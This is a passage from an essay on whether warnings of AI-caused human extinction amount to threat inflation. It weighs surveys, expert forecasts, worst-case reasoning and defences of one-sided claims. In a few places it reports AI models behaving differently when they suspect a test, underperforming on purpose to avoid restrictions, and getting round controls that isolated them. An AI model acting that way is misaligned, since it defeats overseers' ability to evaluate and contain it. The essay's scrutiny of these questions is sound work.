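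Most of these experts have a stake in the debate. *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy* (Kayser-Bril, 2026) contrasts AI companies with the tobacco industry, which called for more research when science threatened its sales. Kayser-Bril argues that AI companies protect themselves by filling the debate with possible future dangers. But these companies would lose money if governments took the warnings seriously enough to stop them, so it isn't obvious whether exaggerating the dangers is in their interest.

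Safety researchers have a stake too, since their field would shrink if people stopped worrying. Friedman makes a similar point about defence analysts, who need threats to get funding, invitations and government jobs. He thinks this leads to selective speech more than to dishonesty, and that people who choose to study weapons are already more inclined to see threats.

The answers in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* fit this pattern. Severin Field asked AI experts whether catastrophic risks from AI are generally overstated, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Safety researchers averaged 1.6, academics 3.3 and people in industry 3.6. The sample included only about ten safety researchers, and we can't tell from the averages whether people's jobs shape their opinions or their opinions lead them to their jobs. Either way, excluding everyone with a stake would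 exclude most of the people who have studied the question.

An analyst with no financial stake may still have a reputation to protect. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) cites Keynyn Brysse and colleagues, who argued that climate scientists may understate risks to avoid seeming alarmist. If AI researchers do the same, a warning stronger than their consensus could be more accurate.

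### Three possible substitutes

One alternative is to compare warnings with the forecasts of a large panel. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey, the median expert put the chance of an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity at 1% by 2030 and 5% by 2050, assuming rapid AI progress. Sudden extinction would count as such a catastrophe, so it can't be more likely than one. Hubinger's figure for extinction by 2036 is more than double the median expert's 2050 figure for a much less deadly disaster, even though the expert's figure assumes rapid progress, the more dangerous scenario.

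That makes him an outlier by this standard, but a median marks only the middle of a range. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, found that disagreement between experts accounted for about half of the variation in the panel's forecasts.

They also found that the vast majority of forecasts fell far short of AI company leaders' warnings about imminent superintelligence. The leaders may have been inflating the threat, or the panel may have been underestimating AI. Forecasters who expect AI to advance slowly will probably also expect its dangers to arrive late, so if the panel underestimated the pace of progress, its risk estimates may also be too low.

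Official scientific assessments are another candidate. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) drew on more than 100 experts and had an advisory panel nominated by over 30 countries and international organisations. Many of these people are not impartial. Bengio, who chaired the work, signed the 2023 letter, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind were among the reviewers. But their interests and opinions differ. The senior advisers included Hinton, who thinks extinction is quite possible, Narayanan, who thinks estimates of its probability are too unreliable to guide policy, and Dietterich, who refused to answer AI Impacts' questions.

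Bengio and colleagues concluded that the likelihood, nature and timing of a loss of control over AI "remain uncertain", and that current systems pose no immediate risk of it. Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* notes that they also reported that expert views on its likelihood vary widely. These findings are enough to reject some warnings. Daily AI Bites' *RED ALERT* (2026) wrongly announced that the assessment "Confirms We're Running Toward Extinction". A claim in February 2026 that existing chatbots were about to escape human control would also have gone beyond the assessment. But the assessment gives no probability of extinction, so it can't show that 10% is too high or that 1% is too low. It also goes out of date quickly. It was published five months before OpenAI's models got round the controls isolating them.

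A third approach is to ask what opponents agree on. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a 2023 project in which 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics spent eight weeks reading, forecasting and arguing. The worried group's median estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Many participants said their changes were unrelated to the arguments they had heard.

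The worried and sceptical groups agreed on more than these figures suggest. Both thought it about 90% likely that AI would outperform humans in nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100. The worried group gave a 40% chance, and the sceptics a 30% chance, that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being within the next thousand years. Many sceptics thought even their own estimates of existential risk were worryingly high. A campaigner who says that AI could eventually do humanity terrible harm is therefore making a claim that both groups accept.

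Agreement is less helpful for judging disputed claims. Kaufmann compares his standard of plausibility to a definition by the political scientist Jack Snyder, who asked whether a claim would lose credibility under rigorous, disinterested and public evaluation. The eight weeks of argument are about as close as the AI debate has come to such an evaluation, and neither the 20% estimate nor the 0.12% estimate lost its supporters. The participants weren't a typical sample, and staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, had helped find the worried ones. Still, if informed opponents can't persuade each other to abandon their estimates, a critic can't call Hubinger's figure inflated just because many experts reject it.

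### Double standards and circular arguments

Kaufmann's other marks are more useful here, because they concern how a speaker reasons, and we can check that without knowing the right probability.

In the adversarial collaboration, the worried group gave more weight to theoretical arguments with several steps, while the sceptics doubted that such arguments are useful for forecasting. A reader who commented on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary suggested testing for a double standard by asking whether the worried group also trusts long theoretical arguments on other subjects. Trusting them on all subjects would be consistent, though possibly mistaken, but trusting them only when they conclude that AI is dangerous would be special pleading.

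Another commenter replied that anyone who predicts something unprecedented has to argue from theory, because there is no historical record to cite. That explains why worried people use such arguments, but it doesn't make the arguments more reliable.

Circular reasoning can appear in discussions of safety tests. Suppose a campaigner says that we can't trust AI models when they behave well in a test, because they are deceptive. When asked how he knows they are deceptive, he says that they behave suspiciously well in tests. On this reasoning, both good and bad test results confirm the danger. The argument about Saddam Hussein's weapons and intentions has the same structure.

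To avoid circular reasoning, a campaigner needs evidence of deception other than the good results themselves, and some exists. Bengio and colleagues reproduce reasoning that OpenAI's o3 model generated during safety evaluations, including a passage that raises the possibility of a test and of deliberately performing badly to be deployed. In other experiments, models scored lower on tests of their abilities after being told that high scores would lead to restrictions. These findings are a good reason to be cautious about reassuring test results, but they don't show that any particular model faked its good behaviour. A campaigner who treats every clean result as a trick is still reasoning in a circle.

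### Worst cases on every question

Of the signs of threat inflation, the worst-case pattern fits many extinction warnings best, at least on the surface. A typical warning claims that superintelligence will arrive within a few years, that aligning it will be extremely difficult, and that governments and companies won't slow down in time. On each question, the speaker has chosen one of the most alarming answers.

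A simple calculation shows why this looks suspicious. Suppose each of the three alarming answers has a one-in-five chance of being right. If the questions are unrelated, the chance that all three are right is

0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.8%

Someone who confidently asserts all three is either describing a very unlikely combination or picking answers for their effect.

The obvious reply is that these questions are related. If superintelligence arrives soon, researchers have less time to learn how to align it, and legislators have less time to pass laws. Keep the one-in-five chance that it arrives soon. Suppose that if it does, there is a 60% chance that nobody will know how to align it, and that if both happen, there is an 80% chance that nobody will slow down. The combined probability is now

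0.2 × 0.6 × 0.8 = 9.6%

This is 12 times as high only because bad news on one question makes bad news on the others more likely. The numbers are invented, but forecasters reason in a similar way. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey, optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress raises the risk because it leaves society less time to adapt.

A consistent pattern may also come from a single view of what AI is. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field found that experts' opinions fell into two clusters. Some experts saw AI as a controllable tool and tended to believe that future systems will have no goals of their own, that people can always switch them off, and that catastrophic risks are overstated. Others saw future AI as an uncontrollable agent and tended to reject those claims.

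The two sides of the adversarial collaboration also started from different assumptions. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly. The worried group started from the observation that the arrival of a more intelligent species, such as humans, has often led to the extinction of less intelligent ones. Someone who starts from that observation will give gloomy answers to many questions without choosing any of them to frighten people.

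This reply is persuasive, but it doesn't excuse every pessimist. Field showed that people's beliefs about AI are correlated, whereas Kaufmann's mark depends on whether the questions are logically related. People's opinions on taxes and gun control also tend to be correlated, although the right answer to one is little evidence about the right answer to the other. Field's correlations may also be weak. He counted some as low as 0.25, at which one belief accounts for only about 6% of the variation in the other. A shared worldview can explain why a sincere person always expects the worst, but the worldview may be wrong.

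Some of the links are also weaker than they look. Short timelines make it less likely that researchers will solve alignment *in time*, but they don't show that the problem itself is extremely difficult. A speaker who says that no amount of research would be enough therefore needs evidence other than short timelines.

Other predictions can make each other less likely. Rapid, visible progress, for example, might frighten governments into acting. The median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey saw a 50% chance that by 2030 the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds. Two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign access to two of Anthropic's most capable models, though this didn't count as restricting an initial release because the company had already released them. Someone who predicts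 both very fast progress and complete government inaction therefore has to explain why the progress wouldn't prompt governments to act.

Worst-case analysis can be honest if the speaker labels it as such. Lin (2012) writes that many intelligence analysts feel obliged to present the worst case so that policymakers know how bad things could get, although it is rarely the most likely case. Worst-case analysis becomes threat inflation when a speaker presents several worst cases in a row as what she expects, without evidence for each.

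A good way to tell the difference is to check how the speaker answers a question on which their worldview doesn't require the alarming answer. The danger from today's models is one such question, because someone can fear that superintelligence will kill us and still think current chatbots are fairly safe, as Hubinger and Coxon both do. A campaigner who also insisted that current models are already plotting against us would have a much harder time claiming that the evidence just happened to support the alarming answer every time.

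## Arguments for one-sided warnings, and the same test applied to reassurance

Some people admit that a warning is one-sided and argue that it is justified anyway. They have four main defences:

| Defence | Premises | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Stakes | Extinction would be the worst loss imaginable, so even a small chance of it calls for drastic action. People act only when a danger sounds likely. | Campaigners may make extinction sound likely. |
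| Role | Audiences know that advocates argue for one side, and they allow for it. | One-sided warnings mislead nobody. |
| Counterweight | Others play the danger down, so the public underrates it. Warnings that lean the other way bring people closer to the truth. | Campaigners may overstate the danger. |
| Sincerity | The speaker believes the strong claim, and people do nothing wrong by saying what they believe. | The strong claim is fair. |

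### What high stakes justify

High stakes are a good reason to act on a small probability. Suppose flood barriers for a warehouse cost £10,000 and would prevent £1 million of damage. The owner should buy them if the probability of a flood (*p*) multiplied by the loss (*L*) is greater than the cost of the barriers (*C*):

*p* × *L* > *C*, or *p* > *C* ÷ *L*

Here the threshold is 1%. If the goods in the warehouse were worth twice as much, the threshold would fall to 0.5%, but a flood would be no more likely. Similarly, the size of the loss means that governments should act on a lower probability of extinction, but it doesn't make extinction more probable. A campaigner can therefore call for immediate action as urgently as she likes while saying that extinction probably won't happen.

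The premise that people act only when a danger sounds likely is doubtful, since most homeowners insure against fire without expecting one. Overstating the probability also distorts the calculation the defence relies on. If a surveyor tells the warehouse owner that the chance of a flood is 50% when the evidence supports 5%, the owner will be willing to pay up to £500,000 for protection worth £50,000. Slowing AI also has downsides, and people who believe an inflated figure may accept measures that the real one wouldn't justify. If the real figure does justify the measures, the campaigner can quote it instead.

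*The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, by Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, rejects the argument from stakes altogether. It compares the argument to Pascal's wager, which holds that people should believe in God because hell would be infinitely bad. An infinite loss multiplied by any probability above zero is still infinite, so the probability no longer matters. This is a good objection to anyone who treats extinction as infinitely bad, but not to someone who counts it as eight billion deaths and puts the chance at 5%, because the probability still matters in that calculation.

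Richards and colleagues consider extinction by a rogue AI extremely unlikely, so their real disagreement with her is about the probability. They suspect that most AI researchers agree with them "at some level", because few want their data centres destroyed or their field regulated like nuclear weapons. That reluctance is weak evidence, since Hubinger was working at Anthropic when he put the risk above 10%.

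### What audiences expect from a speaker

The role defence works best in court, because jurors know that the defence barrister is paid to argue for one side, they also hear the prosecution, and a judge can stop either side from misstating the evidence. A campaign group with "Stop AI" on its leaflets can partly rely on the same defence, since readers can see which side it is on. But those readers may never hear the other side, and the experiments on selective disclosure found that people don't adjust enough for selective evidence even when they know it is selective. The defence also covers only the group's choice of arguments, because readers don't expect an advocate to misreport what experts believe.

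Scientists can't rely on this defence when they speak as scientists, because people listen to them for an assessment of the evidence. A climatologist or AI researcher who wants to argue for one side has to say so.

Company staff are a harder case because audiences disagree about how to interpret what they say. Some readers took Hubinger's post as expert testimony, some as a confession, and some as marketing. People who hear a confession will probably raise their estimate of the danger more than people who hear expert testimony, and those who hear marketing may ignore it. No single allowance for bias could be right for all of them, so employees should say in what capacity they are speaking and how they reached their view.

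An anonymous campaign has no defence of this kind. If an unnamed account posts alarming videos about AI, viewers can't tell whether they came from a safety group, a rival company or someone posting for fun, so they don't know how much to adjust for bias or in which direction. The same is true of anonymous videos that make fun of the danger.

### What sincerity proves

Yudkowsky and Soares write in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that they don't mean its claim that everyone will die as hyperbole. According to *Isn't this all just fear-mongering by AI leaders to increase status*, a page on the book's website, they were giving such warnings before today's AI companies existed, and they advised Altman and Musk against founding OpenAI. There is little reason to doubt that they believe what they say.

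This clears them of lying, and under Rosenberg's definition of threat inflation, their warning counts as threat emphasis. But people can be sincerely wrong. In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, the science writer Philip Ball (2026) argues that technology companies spent years promoting a myth of brilliant men whose inventions nobody else can understand, and that they now seem to believe it. If he is right, the companies' alarm is sincere but unreliable.

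Groups can also mislead their honest members. In *On Lies and Liars*, Gabriel Alfour describes a newcomer who raises reasonable concerns about a group, is persuaded by polished answers that older members prepared long ago, and then repeats those answers in good faith. His examples are ideological groups and people playing an "inside game", but he accepts that the same is true of any group, which would include one that expects doom.

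Sincerely believing a view justifies stating it and giving reasons for it, but not quoting only the experts who agree, because a sincere speaker can still know that other experts don't.

### John's case against openness

The philosopher Stephen John offers a more surprising defence of leaving things out. In *Epistemic trust and the ethics of science communication*, he uses climate science to argue that scientists have no basic obligation to be sincere, open, honest or transparent.

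He starts from how non-experts learn from scientists. As Figdor (2023) reconstructs his account in *Science Journalism and Epistemic Virtues in Science Communication*, they need to accept that they should believe claims that meet scientific standards, and that scientific institutions work well enough for scientists' public claims to do so. But many people have false ideas about how good science works. They may think, for example, that scientists should never cling to a theory, although new theories often need stubborn defenders until someone can collect the evidence. If such people see how scientists really work, they may mistakenly conclude that something is wrong.

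In 2009, someone published private emails between climate scientists just before an international summit. In one, a scientist described using a "trick" to "hide the decline". Moore (2018) says in *Transparency and the Dynamics of Trust and Distrust* that on closer inspection the emails showed nothing like fraud, but many readers thought they did. More openness therefore left those readers with less accurate beliefs.

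John makes a similar point about uncertainty. If scientists admit how unsure they are, the public may take it as incompetence and governments may do nothing. He concedes that honesty should be the default, but thinks a scientist may sometimes do better to give a falsely precise figure that leads people to a true belief. He calls this "well-leading", as opposed to misleading. A campaigner could likewise argue that if she admits extinction estimates are guesses, people will wrongly conclude there is nothing to worry about.

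The argument depends on the speaker knowing which belief is true. Climate scientists could lead people towards a belief backed by a large body of evidence and a broad consensus. Informed people disagree about whether the probability of human extinction from AI is nearer 0.1% or 50%, so a speaker who hides the uncertainty may be leading her audience away from the truth.

John's argument about sincerity even counts against some warnings. He says scientists should sometimes keep even a well-founded belief to themselves if it hasn't been peer reviewed. By that rule, Hubinger should perhaps not have posted his 10% figure, and the executives Coxon accused of softening their words in public were behaving properly.

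John also sets a limit, which he calls a ban on "wishful speaking". Roughly, a wishful speaker makes a claim because it would be useful for people to believe it, when the evidence doesn't meet the proper standard. A campaigner who picks 50% because 5% wouldn't frighten anyone is speaking wishfully. *Scientific deceit* (John 2018) treats wishful speaking as a form of misleading communication and illustrates it with research that drug companies manage behind the scenes.

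John's critics doubt that well-leading works, even when the speaker is right. Moore points out that scientists can't disclose it without ruining the effect, and that it works only on people who already trust them. When the audience is suspicious, as it often is with AI companies, finding out makes things worse. Moore compares John's approach to that of American doctors in 1961, when about 90% in one survey said they would choose not to tell patients they had cancer. Kelsall, in *The trust-based communicative obligations of expert authorities*, also rejects John's position, calling it epistemic paternalism.

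Figdor objects that scientists compete with newspapers, companies and campaigners for people's belief, and a rival has good reason to reveal what a scientist left out. Moore suggests that people can instead rely on intermediaries who have time to look closely. During the AIDS epidemic, for example, the activist group ACT UP learned enough about clinical trials to scrutinise them on patients' behalf. Journalists or independent evaluators could do the same with AI companies, but only if the companies show them what is uncertain.

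### Sales pitches and distraction

Critics of extinction warnings make two serious complaints about their effects: that they sell AI, and that they draw attention away from nearer harms.

Serazio (2026) argues in *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch* that companies worth trillions need investors to believe they are selling the most powerful technology ever made, and that few things sound more powerful than something that could wipe out humanity. He grants that the risks may be real, but thinks the warnings work as advertising whether or not anyone intends them to.

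Coxon, whose post said this was "not a marketing stunt", told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he left Anthropic two months before any of his shares would have vested. He therefore had no financial interest in raising the company's value, which is a good answer to the charge that he was selling something. It doesn't answer Serazio, whose argument is about the effects of such warnings. But Serazio doesn't show that extinction warnings attract more customers and investors than they frighten away, and he describes AI as deeply unpopular.

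Even proof that a company had a sales motive for its warning would not show how large the danger is. Suppose a reader puts the risk at 5% and thinks a company would be three times as likely to issue a warning if the danger were serious as if it weren't. The warning should raise her estimate to about 14%, because the odds go from 1 to 19 to 3 to 19. If she then learns that the company would have issued the same warning either way to impress investors, she should return to 5%, but the motive gives her no reason to go lower. Yudkowsky and Soares make the same point. Knowing whether talk of danger is profitable can help us judge how far to trust a chief executive, but it can't help us predict how a superintelligent machine would behave.

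Governments pass a limited number of laws and researchers have limited time, so Richards and colleagues argue that making extinction a global priority would distract both from surveillance, disinformation, job losses and the military use of AI. They also think some remedies conflict. For example, restricting the open release of AI models might prevent a rogue system but could make it harder to promote transparency or break up monopolies.

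Kayser-Bril believes this has already happened in Europe. He points out that European Commission documents from 2021 didn't mention societal collapse as a risk of AI. In September 2023, the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, repeated the wording of the open letter on extinction and then praised voluntary rules that AI companies had designed. A few months later, he says, she pushed to weaken much of the EU's AI Act. The order of events fits his theory, but she may have had other reasons.

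The best evidence against the complaint of distraction comes from experiments by Hoes and Gilardi, which found no consistent sign that extinction headlines reduced concern about present harms. The blog post *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* concludes from them that the claim of distraction "simply is not true". That goes too far, because Hoes and Gilardi measured what members of the public thought after reading a few headlines, not how parliaments spend their time. Hoes was more careful, telling the University of Zurich that discussion of long-term risks doesn't *automatically* come at the expense of present ones.

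If extinction warnings do draw attention away from nearer harms, that is a reason to give even accurate warnings less space, but it isn't evidence that the warnings are exaggerated.

### "Only 3% of AI researchers worry about the apocalypse"

People who play down the danger can use the same four defences. *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the Pentagon rejected the September warning. An official could have defended the rejection by arguing that panic would do the country too much harm, that everyone expects governments to sound calm, that the press was full of dire predictions, or that he sincerely believed there was no danger. None of these arguments would have shown that the danger was small. Reassurance therefore has to pass the same test as alarm, and one popular statistic fails it.

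In June and July 2024, a team at University College London asked AI researchers, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) sorts the 3,718 written answers into 51 categories, putting some answers in as many as three. Existential risk came up in 3.4% of the answers. The blog Intelligibberish reported this under the headline *Only 3% of AI Researchers Worry About the Apocalypse*.

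The researchers had to name their single greatest worry, so the result doesn't show how many worry about extinction at all. Few homeowners would name fire as their greatest worry about their house, but most still own a smoke alarm. The headline's reasoning would also imply that only 4.5% of AI researchers worry about bias and only 1.3% about the environment, which critics of extinction warnings would be unlikely to accept.

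The survey shows how much the form of the question matters. When O'Donovan and colleagues let researchers choose from a list of possible harms, the use of people's data without consent was among the top three. But when researchers had to write down their greatest worry, only 4.0% mentioned privacy and 1.1% mentioned training data.

The choice of categories matters too. Another 4.0% of answers were about aligning AI with human values or keeping it under control, which is how most people who fear extinction describe the problem. Since one answer could count in both categories, between 4.0% and 7.4% mentioned at least one of them. Adding disempowerment, advanced AI and unspecified fears about safety brings the maximum to 12%. The largest single category, malicious use, had 10.6%. No worry dominated, so almost any of them can look like a fringe concern by itself.

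Intelligibberish was more accurate below the headline. The summary says that almost nobody ranks existential risk as their *top* concern, and the article also says that a researcher can take catastrophic risks seriously and still worry more about misinformation. *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, by Karanam, a member of the UCL team, is also more accurate in its text than in its title. The full title adds "Our survey suggests not", but the text correctly says that 3% were *most* worried about the existential threat and mentions that a larger group feared losing control.

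O'Donovan and colleagues used the right wording in their paper, but they took the 3% as a sign that researchers tend to see AI as normal technology and not as potential superintelligence. That conclusion is doubtful, because 51% of researchers in the same survey agreed that artificial general intelligence, usually understood as AI that matches people at most mental work, is inevitable.

The survey is still more useful than a list of doom probabilities for learning which problems researchers want solved first, and it is good evidence that most of them are not preoccupied with extinction. But it has the usual weaknesses of a low response rate and old data. O'Donovan and colleagues give a response rate of 7.6%, which counts everyone who started the survey. AI Impacts criticised it for a rate of 4%, which matches the 4,260 people whose answers the team analysed out of 99,516 invited. Tech Brew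 (2025) was already warning readers that spring that the survey predated reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering.

In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, the median researcher put the chance of extinction or similar disempowerment at 5%, which means at least half gave a chance of 5% or more. Someone retelling this from memory could also easily say that 5% of researchers expect extinction, which sounds reassuring because it makes the worried ones a small minority. If 5% had been certain of disaster and everyone else had said zero, the median would have been zero.

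### "The base rate of human extinction is zero"

The fact that humanity has never gone extinct doesn't imply that the probability of extinction is zero. Some sceptics argue that any estimate should start from the base rate, which is how often something has happened in comparable cases, and that this rate is zero. Forecasters rightly start from base rates, and someone who predicts an unprecedented event does owe us strong reasons.

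Humans have existed for roughly 300,000 years. If the chance of extinction had been 1 in 100,000 every year, we would have had about a 5% chance of lasting this long. Our survival is therefore fairly good evidence that the yearly risk has been below that level, which works out at about 0.1% per century. That is low, but it isn't zero. (Even this may be too generous, because any generation that checks the record will find that humans have survived so far.)

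More importantly, those years are evidence about the risk from asteroids, volcanoes and disease, but not from superintelligent AI, which didn't exist in any of them. Similarly, a woman who has driven for thirty years without a crash hasn't learned how safe she would be on her first day flying a helicopter.

The sceptic who puts the base rate of extinction at zero has also chosen which cases to count. More than 99% of the species that have ever lived are extinct, so a campaigner could just as accurately put the base rate at over 99%. That figure covers hundreds of millions of years and is almost useless for estimating the risk over the next fifty, but it is no worse a guide than the sceptic's zero.

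Starting from exactly zero also prevents any evidence from raising the estimate, because updating multiplies the odds and zero times anything is zero. A person who started there could watch an AI system take over one country after another without raising her estimate of the chance of human extinction. She should start from a small number above zero, and she then has to justify that choice.

### Whether insiders play the danger down

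Misreported surveys are easier to check than the charge that people who know the technology best fear it more than they admit. Coxon said that executives and senior researchers "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible" while expressing fear in private. Marks partly supported him, saying that more senior employees are generally more worried. Axios reported that dozens of people inside the AI companies had sounded increasingly frightened over several months.

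Coxon's account is first-hand, but he gave no names or figures to compare with public statements. People also speak loosely among friends, so someone who says over a drink that we are all going to die may put the chance at 5% when asked to think about it. If Coxon is right, the public is wrong about what insiders think. That mistake is worth correcting, but the insiders may still be wrong about the danger.

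Yudkowsky and Soares give Altman as an example. In 2015, he wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". When he testified to Congress in 2023, they say, he listed privacy, child safety, disinformation and other concerns but never mentioned this one. If he still believed this, legislators who wanted to know the greatest dangers of AI needed to hear it. But he signed the open letter on extinction later that month, so he wasn't hiding the view from the public for long.

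Leahy and Alfour (2023) had made a broader version of Coxon's charge three years earlier, in *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy*. They accused much of the AI safety community of privately believing that all progress towards general AI should stop, and that otherwise there is a more than 10% chance that everyone will die. They said these people avoided outright lies but kept quiet about their views to seem reasonable and gain influence. Their main example was support for "responsible scaling policies", under which companies keep building more powerful AI as long as they meet certain safety conditions. When Leahy and Alfour called for a stop, politicians and others told them that most safety experts disagreed.

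They called this behaviour lying. A reader objected that most people would call it misleading, and that it isn't dishonest to support a second-best policy. Someone who wants a minimum wage of $20 can campaign for $15 because it is more likely to pass, as long as she doesn't pretend that $15 is what she wants. The reader is right on both points. But if a researcher who thinks AI progress should stop praises a scaling policy and says nothing else, he is telling a half-truth, because politicians will probably conclude that he considers the policy safe enough.

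Leahy and Alfour singled out Paul Christiano, whose ideas were behind many of the scaling policies, for his silence. In a comment on *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy*, Christiano called the post misleading and said he didn't think he had ever hidden his views. He often said that the risk would be lower if people built AI later and more slowly, though he usually added that this would be costly and politically difficult. Leaving a view out of one document is different from hiding it, and Leahy and Alfour didn't show that he had hidden his.

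In his follow-up, Alfour explained that he counts any communication as a lie if it predictably leaves people more wrong, even by accident. Under this definition, which is much broader than the traditional one, a campaigner who predictably leaves people too frightened would also be lying.

### What the counterweight argument needs

Some reassurance is clearly misleading, and some insiders may be understating their concerns. Defenders of the counterweight argument conclude that warnings should stress the danger to compensate. For that to work, a campaigner has to know that her audience underrates the danger and by how much.

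She can't find this out from surveys of the public. The median American estimate of the risk of extinction from AI was 15%, 2% or one in 30 million, depending on how researchers asked. If 15% is right, the public is already more worried than the typical AI researcher. She would also need to know the correct level, which experts dispute.

Suppose a campaigner somehow knows both that the evidence supports a risk of 5% and that a company has persuaded a listener the risk is 1%. If the listener simply averages the figures she hears, the campaigner can bring her to 5% by saying 9%. But if the listener trusts the campaigner twice as much as the company, she ends up at 6.3%. She also ends up at 6.3% if she trusts everyone equally but a second campaigner says 9%, and with five campaigners she reaches 7.7%. A listener who never heard the company will believe 9%.

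Opposite exaggerations are especially unlikely to cancel out when the true probability is low, because there is far more room to exaggerate upwards. If the true probability is 5% and a campaigner says 50%, a company would have to say minus 40% to bring the average back to 5%. The lowest it can say is zero, which leaves a listener who averages the two claims at 25%.

People also tend to choose their sources. If half the public listens only to the company and believes 1%, while the other half listens only to the campaigner and believes 9%, the average is an accurate 5% even though nobody believes that figure. The first half will oppose some worthwhile precautions, and the second will support some that aren't worthwhile. Errors about different things can't cancel either. If someone thinks extinction is ten times too likely and a century too far away, the error about timing doesn't correct the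 error about probability.

The defenders are right that an honest speaker can leave a listener with too low an estimate. If the campaigner says 5%, a listener who has already heard 1% and averages the two will end up at 3%. But the campaigner can also explain what is wrong with the lower figure. If the company cited the 3% from the UCL survey, she can say, "That 3% is the share who called extinction their greatest worry. In another survey, the middle estimate of the risk was 5%." A listener who understands this has a reason to disregard the company's figure, and the campaigner hasn't had to exaggerate her own.
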